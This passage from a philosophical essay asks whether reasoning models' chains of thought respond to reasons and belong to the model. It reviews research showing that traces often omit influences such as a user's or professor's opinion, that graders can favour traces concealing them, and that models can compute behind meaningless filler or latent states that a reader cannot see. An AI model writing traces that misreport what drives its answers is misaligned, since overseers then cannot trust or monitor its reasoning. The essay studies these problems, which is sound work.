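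In the corruption tests by Lanham's group, a model that carried a planted 20% through its calculation was copying in this sense, since the figure in the problem was still 24%. But relying on earlier text isn't always a fault. A doctor who has worked out a dose on paper normally uses the result without repeating the calculation, and a trace would be useless to a model that checked every line against the question. Copying is a failure to respond to reasons when the question contains a reason to reject the copied line and the model could have noticed it.

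The same distinction applies to motives. Suppose an experimenter plants the thought "I should go along with the professor", and the model considers the patient's kidneys and answers A because the record favours it. The answer responds to the medical reasons despite the planted motive. But we can't tell from the trace whether the model rejected deference or just ignored the sentence. Asking it afterwards may not help, since models sometimes deny that a planted thought influenced them. A model can respond to reasons without accepting or rejecting the motive, so a silent correction can meet that condition even if we can't tell what the model endorses.

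### Answers that change for the wrong reasons

A process that responds to reasons should also stay the same when the reasons do. von Recum and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the part of the trace the model had already written. The paraphrase kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt. These appeared in about 15% of sentences in ordinary traces, but in about 8% of the sentences the models wrote after the paraphrase. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration, including introducing false claims. The models did worse because the style had changed, although the reasons were the same.

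In their hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues also found that facts unrelated to the job often counted against candidates. For example, when the model wrote that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish, it was more likely to reject them. The model is reacting to a fact it has stated openly, so its trace has some influence, but it is hard to see why speaking another language would be a reason not to interview someone. Fischer and Ravizza would want to know whether the model's reactions to other facts make sense, since one strange reaction in an otherwise sensible pattern matters less than a consistently strange pattern.

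*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's opinion affects models' moral judgements. The researchers gave two small models, one from Google's Gemma family and one derived from DeepSeek-R1, posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other people had already judged each case. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." With this sentence, the Gemma model's agreement with the human judgements fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 72.3% to 62.5%. Among 500 responses from each model, the researchers found at least 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that explicitly mentioned the user's opinion.

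The suggestion was the same for every post, so it contained no information about which posters were in the wrong. But a model that saw only one post could not know that, and another person's opinion about a dispute can be a reason to reconsider. Fischer and Ravizza expect agents to recognise more reasons than they act on. Here, the suggestion influenced the models' answers, but their traces rarely presented it as a reason.

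Im and colleagues isolate the suggestion's effect by using a single finished response, because two traces differ at random even when the prompt is the same. At every point in the response, they calculate how likely each possible next word is with and without the suggestion in the prompt. The response up to that point is identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the suggestion. They then train a small additional network to change the model's internal states so that one set of probabilities turns into the other, and look for the places where its changes matter most.

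Many of these places were in the wording of the question or in line breaks, indentation and punctuation, and fewer were in the words that carried the argument. To check this in the original model, the researchers copied its internal states at those places from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. This closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as copying the same number of states from random places. They call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but more than four-fifths of the gap remained.

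One post was by someone who had complained about a delayed flight in front of the cabin crew. When the researchers simulated removing the suggestion at a single indentation, the model became more likely to write that this person felt "unfairly" treated, where it might otherwise have written "dismissed". A small change like this can influence a judgement before the model has stated any argument. Similarly, the professor's hint affected which facts a model recalled. The study covers only one kind of suggestion and two small models, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

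### Recognising a reason as a reason

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that today's reasoning models already meet the weak standard. She thinks mental states are defined by what they do, and she argues that models have to weigh demands that often conflict, such as being honest and being helpful. When asked for an opinion on a mediocre novel, a model has no fixed rule for how frank to be, so it has to work out what the user wants and why. She then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

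If weak responsiveness only requires one possible situation in which the model would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it, Sekatskaya is very likely right that models have it. A model that drops a false rule after comparing it with the question seems to meet this standard. But Fischer and Ravizza rejected this standard as too weak for moral responsibility. Sekatskaya treats weak responsiveness as one of five features of agency, along with a stable personality, which current models lack, and she doesn't claim that these models are fully responsible agents. The evidence for moderate responsiveness is mixed, because the same kinds of model that correct a false step can do worse after a harmless paraphrase or count a second language against a candidate.

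A critic could object that even the weak standard requires an agent to recognise reasons. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, which is a good reason to turn it on, but the thermostat doesn't recognise it as one. Kornblith's plover, which pretends to have a broken wing, is much more flexible but still may not think of anything as a reason. On this view, a model that changes its answer when the kidneys change might only be following a learned connection between weak kidneys and drug C. Sekatskaya's own description invites the objection, because she says reasons-responsive agents think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons, while the definition of weak responsiveness she takes from Fischer and Ravizza doesn't say that.

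Models constantly write that one thing is a reason for another, but this is not enough to answer the objection, because the reasons stated in the blackmail traces hardly affect the decision. A better test is whether a model stops counting a reason when something undermines it. Suppose the record included a note that the kidney results belong to another patient. A model that only connects weak kidneys with C would keep choosing C, while one that treats the results as evidence about this patient would set them aside. The experimenter could also add that the company that makes C pays the professor. If the model followed her advice just as often, it would not be treating her opinion as evidence about which drug is best.

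Passing such tests on many subjects would show that the model handles facts as people handle reasons. This would be enough for Sekatskaya, who thinks that recognising a reason consists in having a state that plays that role. A critic who follows Boghossian would still ask whether the model takes the facts to support its conclusion or only behaves as if they do. Editing prompts or traces can't settle that disagreement, but the critic would then need to explain what the doctor does that the model doesn't when she sets aside another person's test result.

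## Whether reasoning shaped by training is the model's own

Suppose a model passes every test of responsiveness because its developers trained it to. The nephew's hypnotist gave the lawyer her devotion to the last wishes of the dead. She too responds well to evidence, but she fails the authorship condition. Whether the model also fails it depends on what training does to its reasoning and on what exactly was wrong with the hypnosis.

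### Rewarding only the answer

A network first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then usually learns to imitate examples of good responses. A reasoning model goes through a further stage, *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, which rewards the final answer and ignores the text of the reasoning. The model writes several responses to a question, each with a trace and an answer. A program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The standard formula for the adjustment is

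∇J = E[(R − b) × Σ_t ∇ log P(token_t | question, token_1, …, token_{t−1})]

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. E is an average over the model's responses. For each token, ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely at that point. R is the reward for the whole response, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for the same question.

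The factor (R − b) is the same for every token in a response. Suppose the model answers the prescription question four times and the program counts C as right. Two responses answer C and earn 1, and two answer A and earn 0, so the baseline is 0.5. The factor is then +0.5 for every token in the C responses and −0.5 for every token in the A responses, whether the token belongs to a sentence about the patient's kidneys, a "Wait" or an idle remark about her age. If one successful trace contains "A professor favours C, so C" and the other discusses only kidneys, training strengthens both by the same factor.

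When a model is trained on whether its answers are right, the updates that make a sentence in its reasoning more or less likely cancel out over many questions if the sentence appears as often in failures as in successes. Training therefore favors writing that goes with right answers. A true statement about what is influencing the model becomes more common only if it goes with right answers, and a false one may become more common for the same reason.

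*Why2Speak*, a paper on training a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, describes a side effect of using the average reward of the sampled responses as the baseline. When all the sampled responses to a prompt make the same choice, they all earn the average, so R − b is zero and the model learns nothing, even if they are all wrong. A model that always followed the professor on some kind of question would never write the alternative that training could reward.

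### Rewarding how the reasoning reads

Developers trained earlier chatbots mostly with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a whole response, including any reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans suspect that this is why those chatbots so rarely acknowledge a cue that influenced their answer. When a Stanford professor's opinion had swayed an answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not R1's reasoning training, did so 7% of the time.

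A reward model sees only one response, which doesn't show that the language model would have answered differently without the professor. It may score a candid remark about her as a mistake, and people may also prefer a clean argument to one full of doubts. Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers use, so they used GPT-4o instead. They gave it pairs of responses with the same answer, one acknowledging the cue and one not, and had it score each from 0 to 10. Leaving out ties, the response that didn't acknowledge the cue won 63% of the time in pairs written by Gemini's reasoning model and 71% in pairs written by Qwen's. A program that checked only the answer would have scored the two responses equally.

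GPT-4o's preferences are only indirect evidence about the graders that shaped real chatbots. The comparison between R1 and V3 is also imperfect, because R1 writes much longer traces and DeepSeek did, to some extent, use a reward model on R1's reasoning to make it harmless. Chua and Evans also have to explain why a model rewarded only for its answers would mention the professor. They suggest that writing a consideration down helps the model weigh it, for example by considering whether the professor misread the question. If so, rewarding only answers encourages a model to disclose an influence when doing so helps it answer. That would fit another of their results, in which a user asked "Are you sure?" and the models, reasoning or not, almost never mentioned that the question had changed their answer.

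A model can also learn candour by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model on R1's reasoning traces, and the rate at which the Llama model acknowledged the professor rose from near zero to 48%.

OpenAI said that because it wanted to monitor o1's chain of thought, it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences. Following this rule removes one incentive for the chain of thought to look good, but doesn't create an incentive for it to be accurate.

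### Training that leaves the trace idle

Training that doesn't grade the trace may also leave it with no effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only the answer, and took two measurements before and after training.

*Causal importance* extends the truncation test to every point in the trace. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to answer after the first k of the trace's T tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. Then

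causal importance = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the same result whichever set of probabilities comes first. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 25% until the last token and then 100%, the measure is about 0.38 with natural logarithms. If the probability before the last token is 95% instead, the measure is about 0.02.

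*Sufficiency* tests whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiment, with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, the trained model worked out slopes and line equations and used them. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it got more answers right, but its traces shrank to vague plans.

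Like the truncation test, causal importance can make an early leaning look like a final decision. Yu and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended low, the direct-answer model did about as well as the model that wrote traces, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, the model that wrote traces was about 18 points more accurate.

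Small changes to training restored both measures. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first had the model imitate a few traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without this step, causal importance ended near 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 traces, causal importance ended near 0.4 and sufficiency near 0.65, and accuracy rose. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without expert traces or any loss of accuracy.

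These repairs concern efficacy and would not necessarily help with awareness. A trace that justifies C by the patient's kidneys could score well on both measures without mentioning that the professor's opinion led the model to consider the kidneys. Improving one measure also does not reliably improve others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models towards one test of faithfulness at a time. Among tests that damage the trace and check the effect on the answer, training towards one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. They did not include the cue test.

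Whether a small model uses its trace on a given task can depend on whether its developers showed it 64 examples beforehand. One could argue from this that the reasoning belongs to the developers.

### The argument that trained reasoning is a performance

Someone who thinks so could argue as follows:

1. Training kept the model's ways of reasoning because they earned reward.
2. Other people set the reward for their own purposes, and the model had no say in it.
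3. If others produce an agent's way of reasoning for their own purposes and without its say, that reasoning is not the agent's own.
4. So the reasoning in a trace is not the model's own, and what looks like reflection is a performance.

The first premise is roughly true, although much of what appears in a trace comes from imitating human text. But it doesn't show that the reasoning is fake. A pupil who learned long division because her teacher gave marks for right answers is still doing long division. The word "performance" suggests an audience, so it fits when a reward model rates the text. When training rewards only outcomes, the trace isn't rated, so it isn't selected for seeming thoughtful. Yu's results suggest that the danger in that case is text that doesn't contribute to the answer.

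The second premise is also true. The developers choose the questions and decide what counts as a right answer, although the model writes the responses that training strengthens. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and philosophers have spent decades inventing cases to test claims like it.

### What manipulation takes away

Derk Pereboom's best-known cases, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), concern a Professor Plum who kills someone for selfish reasons. Plum endorses his motive and would respond to some reasons not to act on it. In one version, neuroscientists produce his thoughts from moment to moment. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and in a third, his family and community trained him to. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not to blame when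 the neuroscientists control him, and that no difference between successive versions is big enough to make him blameworthy. He concludes that nobody deserves blame in such a world.

A trained model looks much like the version of Pereboom's Plum who was programmed at the start of his life. But if Pereboom is right, the ordinary Plum is no more responsible for his actions than the programmed one, so Pereboom's cases can't show that models lack something people have. Pereboom is also writing about blame, and a person might hold a value as her own without deserving blame for acting on it. Anyone who argues that manipulation is a problem for models in particular has to show how it differs from an ordinary past.

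Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, gives a condition for excusing someone whose values were changed by manipulation. In his central case, an exceptionally kind woman, who worked hard to become kind, wakes with the values of a ruthless killer because manipulators replaced hers as she slept. Intuitively, she isn't responsible for what she does that morning. Mele's condition has four parts. Her old values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, she was responsible for having those values, the manipulators changed them suddenly without her consent, and her new values leave her unable to do otherwise except by drawing on what the manipulators put there.

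*On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), a reply to Mele, questions how much intuitions about manipulated agents should count. It suggests that people who disagree about the case may do so because they have different conceptions of responsibility.

Even if we accept Mele's verdict, his condition doesn't obviously apply to a language model. The woman already had a character of her own, which the manipulators destroyed. A network has no values before training, and after the first stage of training it has perhaps a tendency to write like many different people. It was never responsible for any of this. Retraining a finished model is closer to the woman's case. Suppose a model has consistently refused to let a professor's opinion decide a prescription, and its developers train it overnight to defer. That looks like a reversal of values, though Mele would still ask whether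 the model was responsible for the values it lost.

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) uses Mele's work to reach a harsher conclusion. It grants, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. It argues that such robots might still not be autonomous, because it matters how an agent acquired its capacities, and engineers supplied these. This is a clever strategy because a roboticist can't reply by promising to add whatever the robot lacks. But Mele's cases involve replacing values an agent already had, which is different from giving a new agent its first values.

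Mele avoids saying that an agent needs the right kind of past. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values and the power to shed any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously from her first moment. He also imagines *minutelings*, bodies that are grown unconscious, receive a copy of someone's psychology, and then live for one minute. He takes no position on whether they are responsible for what they decide.

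The minuteling is uncomfortably like the process that runs a single conversation, which starts with a ready-made character and then ends. Athena is less like it. Her case is persuasive because she can give up the values she finds in herself, whereas a model that rejects its deference in one conversation is still deferential in the next.

### Frankfurt's reply and the ownership requirement

Frankfurt rejects the third premise. He writes that if a person wholeheartedly identifies with the desire that moves him, then for the purpose of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". On this view, the hypnotised lawyer's devotion to the last wishes of the dead is her own, and whatever a model identified with would be its own too.

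But Frankfurt also requires that a person's attitudes fit reasonably well into the rest of his psychology, or they are not genuinely his. A model might disown deference whenever a prompt looks like an examination question, because training rewarded right answers to such questions, and yet defer without comment when a nurse asks about a real patient. Its disowning of deference would then be an isolated habit. An experimenter can test for this by putting the same conflict between professor and record into many settings unlike the training data. If the model disowns deference in all of them and its answers reflect this, Frankfurt has no reason to deny that the stand is the model's own.

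Fischer and Ravizza think that history matters, and that agents come to own the process behind their actions by "taking responsibility" for it. As Mele describes their account, the agent must see itself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. It must also base both beliefs, in an appropriate way, on its evidence. A child usually acquires such beliefs through experiences like breaking a cup and seeing the pieces and her father's disappointment.

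Models readily write that they made a choice and are sorry for a mistake, so they can at least produce the words for the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet. Hao and Ho changed models' views of themselves with dialogues that described nothing the models had done, so the resulting self-image doesn't rest on the effects of a model's past choices. But a model working on a long task does see some effects, such as a crash in a program it wrote. An experimenter could test whether the model's view of its own part in the crash follows the evidence. If the log shows that someone else's change caused the crash and the model still apologises for its error, the apology is just a learned way of speaking.

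Mele doubts that the third requirement is needed. He imagines Phil, a kind man who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change this belief while he sleeps, without drawing on his experience. The next day Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would deny him the credit because of where that belief came from. The example is convincing because the kindness is Phil's and the surgeons changed only an opinion about it. But if they had implanted the kindness too, along with everything else, the example would raise the same question as models do.

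### The comparison with upbringing

Parents also shape how a child reasons, for purposes she didn't choose, and we don't conclude that her adult judgements are theirs. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) extends this comparison to machines. We prosecute parents who abuse their children, but not parents whose children go astray later in life, so it is unclear when designers should answer for what autonomous machines do. The paper separates autonomy from responsibility, and treats designers' legal liability as a matter of useful incentives. If that is right, a designer could be liable for a decision that was still the machine's own.

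The third premise can't be right as it stands, because it would imply that no one's reasoning is their own. What the hypnotist did must differ from what decent parents do. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. His father influenced him strongly but left him able to reconsider. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

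A model can question a value in a long chain of thought and decide against it, but its decision doesn't last the way a son's rejection of his father's values can. A father also has only one chance to raise his son, whereas developers can test a model, find that it argues against a trait they want, and retrain it until it stops. After many such rounds, a model may endorse its values because training removed whatever would have led it to reject them.

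What the developers reward matters as much as how often they reward it. Rewarding correct sums strengthens an ability the model can use for purposes the developers never thought of, including criticizing the developers, whereas rewarding the sentence "I don't want to choose a drug out of deference" plants a conclusion. Ordinary teaching does both, since parents teach children to count and also to say sorry before they mean it. The hypnotist planted only a conclusion and gave the lawyer no chance to judge it.

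One way to test whether a value is an agent's own is to see what the agent does on learning where the value came from. If the lawyer found out about the hypnotist, she might ask again why the wishes of the dead should bind her, and either drop her devotion or keep it for reasons she could give. An experimenter could tell a model that the makers of C wrote the answer key for its medical training, then give it records that favour A. If the model looks again and switches to A where the records support this, the training did not simply plant the verdict. If it keeps choosing C and finding reasons to, the training planted the verdict as the hypnotist planted the lawyer's devotion. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a very thorough hypnotist would also have prepared the lawyer for the news.

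### Is there anyone to own the reasoning?

All of this assumes that a model can have reasoning of its own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it can't. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that its states are about things for the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own. For Keshet, this kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility. He concludes that language models meet neither requirement and so are not responsible for anything.

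Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality with two examples. Someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that is about the dog for her, and she would be mistaken if there were no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks models are like the thermometer, because they learn relations among words without any contact with what the words refer to.

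His title refers to the random draw that picks each token. Because of it, a model may answer C in one run and A in the next, which can look like a free choice. Keshet replies that randomness makes the answer unpredictable but does not make the model its author. He is right, just as a doctor who decided by rolling a die would not be exercising her judgement. But this refutes only one argument that models choose. A developer can switch the randomness off and the model will still answer, so whether the answer is a choice depends on what produced the probabilities.

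Keshet says that training teaches a model statistical regularities in language and that "sampling is not used during training". This is true when a network is learning to predict text. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, however, the model learns from responses it has sampled itself, and the reward depends on whether they are correct. Reasoning models are therefore not trained only to imitate text, though this doesn't give their words intrinsic meaning.

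Keshet considers the objection that free will requires only a process that responds to reasons. He accepts this standard but denies that models meet it, because statistical correlations govern what they do. But describing a model in terms of correlations doesn't rule out describing it in terms of reasons, just as describing a doctor's nerve cells doesn't rule out saying that the doctor responds to reasons. Experiments can test whether models respond to reasons, and the results so far are mixed.

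*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) develops the point about levels of description into an opposing argument. On List's account, an entity has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does, in the sense that its beliefs and goals make the difference to its actions. We should credit a system with these features if we can't explain its behaviour well without them. A chess program and a thermostat don't qualify, because simpler explanations work. List thinks some AI systems may qualify, though he doesn't claim any current one does.

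List does not think the computer's deterministic steps rule out free will. A description of a system at the level of its goals leaves out most of the detail, so what is fixed in full detail may be open at that level. Predictability does not rule out free will either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he still chooses. Free will also does not require control over everything that formed one's character, since no human being has that.

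The experiment in which a researcher inserts opposite verdicts into the same trace could help test whether a model meets List's requirement of control. If the model's decision not to defer makes the difference between A and C, here and in similar cases, the model has some control in his sense. But his conditions don't cover where the goals came from, and the hypnotised lawyer would meet all of them. List separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought. So a model could count as choosing on his account even if the values behind its choice were not its own.

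Keshet's best example is about commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another write a justification for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. This matters whatever we think about intrinsic meaning, and researchers can measure how often models do it. They could ask a model to take a position on deference, start new conversations that give it good and bad reasons to abandon that position, and see whether it abandons it only for the good ones. They would then have to repeat the experiment after the next round of training, since a principle that changes whenever the developers change the reward is unlikely to be the model's own.

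## Whether reflection has to be put into words

A model may have considered the professor's influence even if its trace leaves her out. A doctor can notice that she is inclined to follow a senior colleague, decide not to, and then write a note that mentions only the patient's kidneys. If a model reasons in its internal states, it may have reflected there even when its trace is unfaithful. Whether that is possible depends on whether reflection needs words, and on what the internal states do.

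### Thinking about a thought

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez credits animals and infants with beliefs, desires and simple reasoning, but denies that they can think about their own thoughts, because he thinks this requires sentences. To ask whether a wish is a good reason to act, a thinker has to hold the wish in mind and consider how it bears on other things she believes and wants. Bermúdez argues that the thought must therefore be in a form that she can attend to and that shows its structure, since what follows from a thought depends on its structure. Sentences meet both conditions. A mental picture can't show the difference between "the researchers need this money" and "if the researchers need this money, I may destroy the will", and the thinker can't attend to a code inside her brain.

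If Bermúdez is right, the lawyer could want to help the researchers without having any language, but she couldn't ask herself whether to act on that wish. She would need a sentence to ask this, but silent speech would be enough. In a language model, the trace is the obvious place to look for such sentences, and the model's internal states seem more like the code in the brain.

The argument is weakest where it moves from thinking about a thought to attending to a sentence. People think about Paris without attending to the word "Paris", and perhaps the lawyer can think about her wish just as directly.

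Other philosophers argue that words matter much less than they seem to. Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider what to do. Considering is itself something people do well or badly, so on that view it would need an earlier act of considering, and so on without end. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make a similar argument about deliberation. A lawyer who rereads her client's papers because she thinks she missed something is deliberating for a reason. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, nobody could ever start. They conclude that people can respond to reasons without deliberating, and that deliberation helps them do it better.

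Peter Railton's *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009) describes agents whose skill lets them respond to reasons as they arise. For example, a doctor talking to a frightened patient may slow down, drop a technical term and wait to mention the worst risk until the patient is calmer. She has good reasons for all of this and doesn't have to put them into words, even to herself.

Arpaly also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck can't do it, and he thinks this makes him a bad boy. Arpaly holds that Huck acts for good moral reasons, because he has come to see Jim as a person, even though his deliberation led him to the opposite conclusion about what to do. Someone who could read only Huck's deliberation would be wrong about his values.

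These arguments are convincing about action, but they don't show that reflection can happen without words. Railton's kind of agent responds to the patient rather than to her own motives. Huck acts well without endorsing what moves him, so his case shows at most that people can have values they haven't reflected on.

A better candidate for reflection without words is a doctor who feels drawn to her colleague's choice of drug, feels uneasy about this, and goes back to the record, all without putting it into words. Bermúdez could reply that the unease is just one more feeling that influences what she does. But if it would vanish once she learned that her colleague had nothing to do with her preference, then it depends on where the preference came from, and it starts to look like a judgement of her motive.

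### Computation behind meaningless text

A model can do useful computation while writing meaningless text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small networks to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains three that sum to a multiple of ten in every place. The strings 12, 45 and 53 qualify, because 1 + 4 + 5 and 2 + 5 + 3 both equal 10. The networks failed when they had to answer immediately, but got every answer right when a row of dots came first.

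The network can use the extra pass at each dot to add two of the strings and check whether a third completes the sum, and the last pass reads the results from the internal states. The networks learned this only from worked solutions whose steps didn't depend on each other. Dots let a network do more work in parallel, but unlike written steps, they don't let it solve problems that need a long series of steps that build on each other.

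The commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots, but some later models do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open-weight models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions of this kind, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

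Brauer and colleagues then converted the internal states at each dot into the numbers they most resembled. When a model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, the number for tungsten tended to appear at the early dots and the number for carbon at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

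To check whether the model used these states, the researchers paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, and copied the states at the dots from one question's run into the other's. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the states came from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

This result doesn't seem to hold for most tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what leading models can do without writing out their reasoning. It found that filler had practically no effect across a range of benchmarks, though repeating the question helped some models moderately. Brauer and colleagues used tasks that split neatly into a few facts or steps, unlike a question about whom to trust.

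So an answer can rest on real intermediate work even when the trace is completely uninformative. But that work looked less like deliberation than one might expect. In the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as when the model answered at once, but spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written.

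Some researchers have built models that reason without text, which is called *latent reasoning*. Unlike filler, it can build each step on the result of the last. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input instead of a token, and can do this several times before the model writes anything. Another design runs the same layers several times. Wang cites evidence that Coconut can beat written reasoning on tasks where it helps to explore several routes and backtrack, and that repeated layers can simulate several steps of a written chain. If a model of this kind reflected on its motives, its reflection would contain no sentence for Bermúdez's thinker to attend to and leave no trace for anyone to read.

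### Text, internal states or extra computation

Wang uses his distinction between the text, the internal states and the extra computation to form three hypotheses about why models do better when they reason before answering. The hypotheses make different predictions, and the evidence for each is weaker than it first looks.

The *text hypothesis* is that the answer depends on the meaning of the written steps. It predicts that changing a relevant step will change the answer, and that an equal amount of extra computation without that step will not have the same effect. Its best support comes from systems designed to make the answer depend on the text, for example by passing a written plan to a separate program that carries it out. This evidence doesn't establish that the same is true of ordinary traces, which often leave out information that affects the answer.

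The *extra-computation hypothesis* is that any way of spending more computation would help about as much. Searching through many possible solutions, or sampling many answers and taking the most common, improves results. But the hypothesis can't explain why changing particular internal states alters a model's reasoning. Wang also objects that someone could redescribe almost any improvement as the result of more computation. He counts the success of dots as evidence for the hypothesis, but this seems too generous, because he defines it in terms of *serial* computation and dots mostly add parallel work.

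The *internal-state hypothesis* is Wang's default view. It predicts that a model will often commit to an answer before the answer appears in the text, and that changing the model's internal states will change its reasoning even where the text is missing or unfaithful. The evidence comes mostly from probes, which can find information that a model isn't using, and from interventions that seldom hold the amount of computation fixed.

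Wang compared the three kinds of method at equal cost on three models. Methods that work on internal states won by 1.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems. Methods that work on the text won by 2.3 points on questions that require several searches, where he had made success depend on a written search plan. Using more computation won by 3.4 points on harder mathematics, and no method clearly won on programming. The margins are small, and he chose some tasks because he expected them to favor a particular hypothesis. The results still suggest that no single answer holds for every task, so a finding about arithmetic may not carry over to a decision about deference.

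His proposed experiment would adapt well to the professor case. A researcher would start with a baseline and add five variations:

1. a trace containing the verdict "I won't defer to her";
2. a trace of the same length without that verdict;
3. a change to the internal states that encode deference;
4. a random change of the same size;
5. extra computation and nothing else.

If only the verdict moves the model from C to A, the rejection happens in the written text. If only changing the states for deference does so, the decision happens in those states. If extra computation works as well as either, the model may just be reading the record more thoroughly, and neither its words nor its states have to contain a view about deference.

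### Words the model does not write

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's internal states already contained "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

A later Anthropic report, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), treats such unwritten words as part of a global workspace. The term comes from *global workspace theory*, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues test whether models have something that plays this role, and take no position on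 whether models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

h_ℓ,t is the internal state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t shifts h_final,t′, and E averages this over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores, as the model's last step does, gives a ranked list of words that the state disposes the model to say. Averaging over many prompts picks out words the model could say if the occasion arose, not just those it is about to say.

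About 25 such patterns are active at a time. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the internal states, but they affect the model's answers far more than that share suggests. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Such replacements produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

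Another experiment used rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line on "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned word had affected the word before it.

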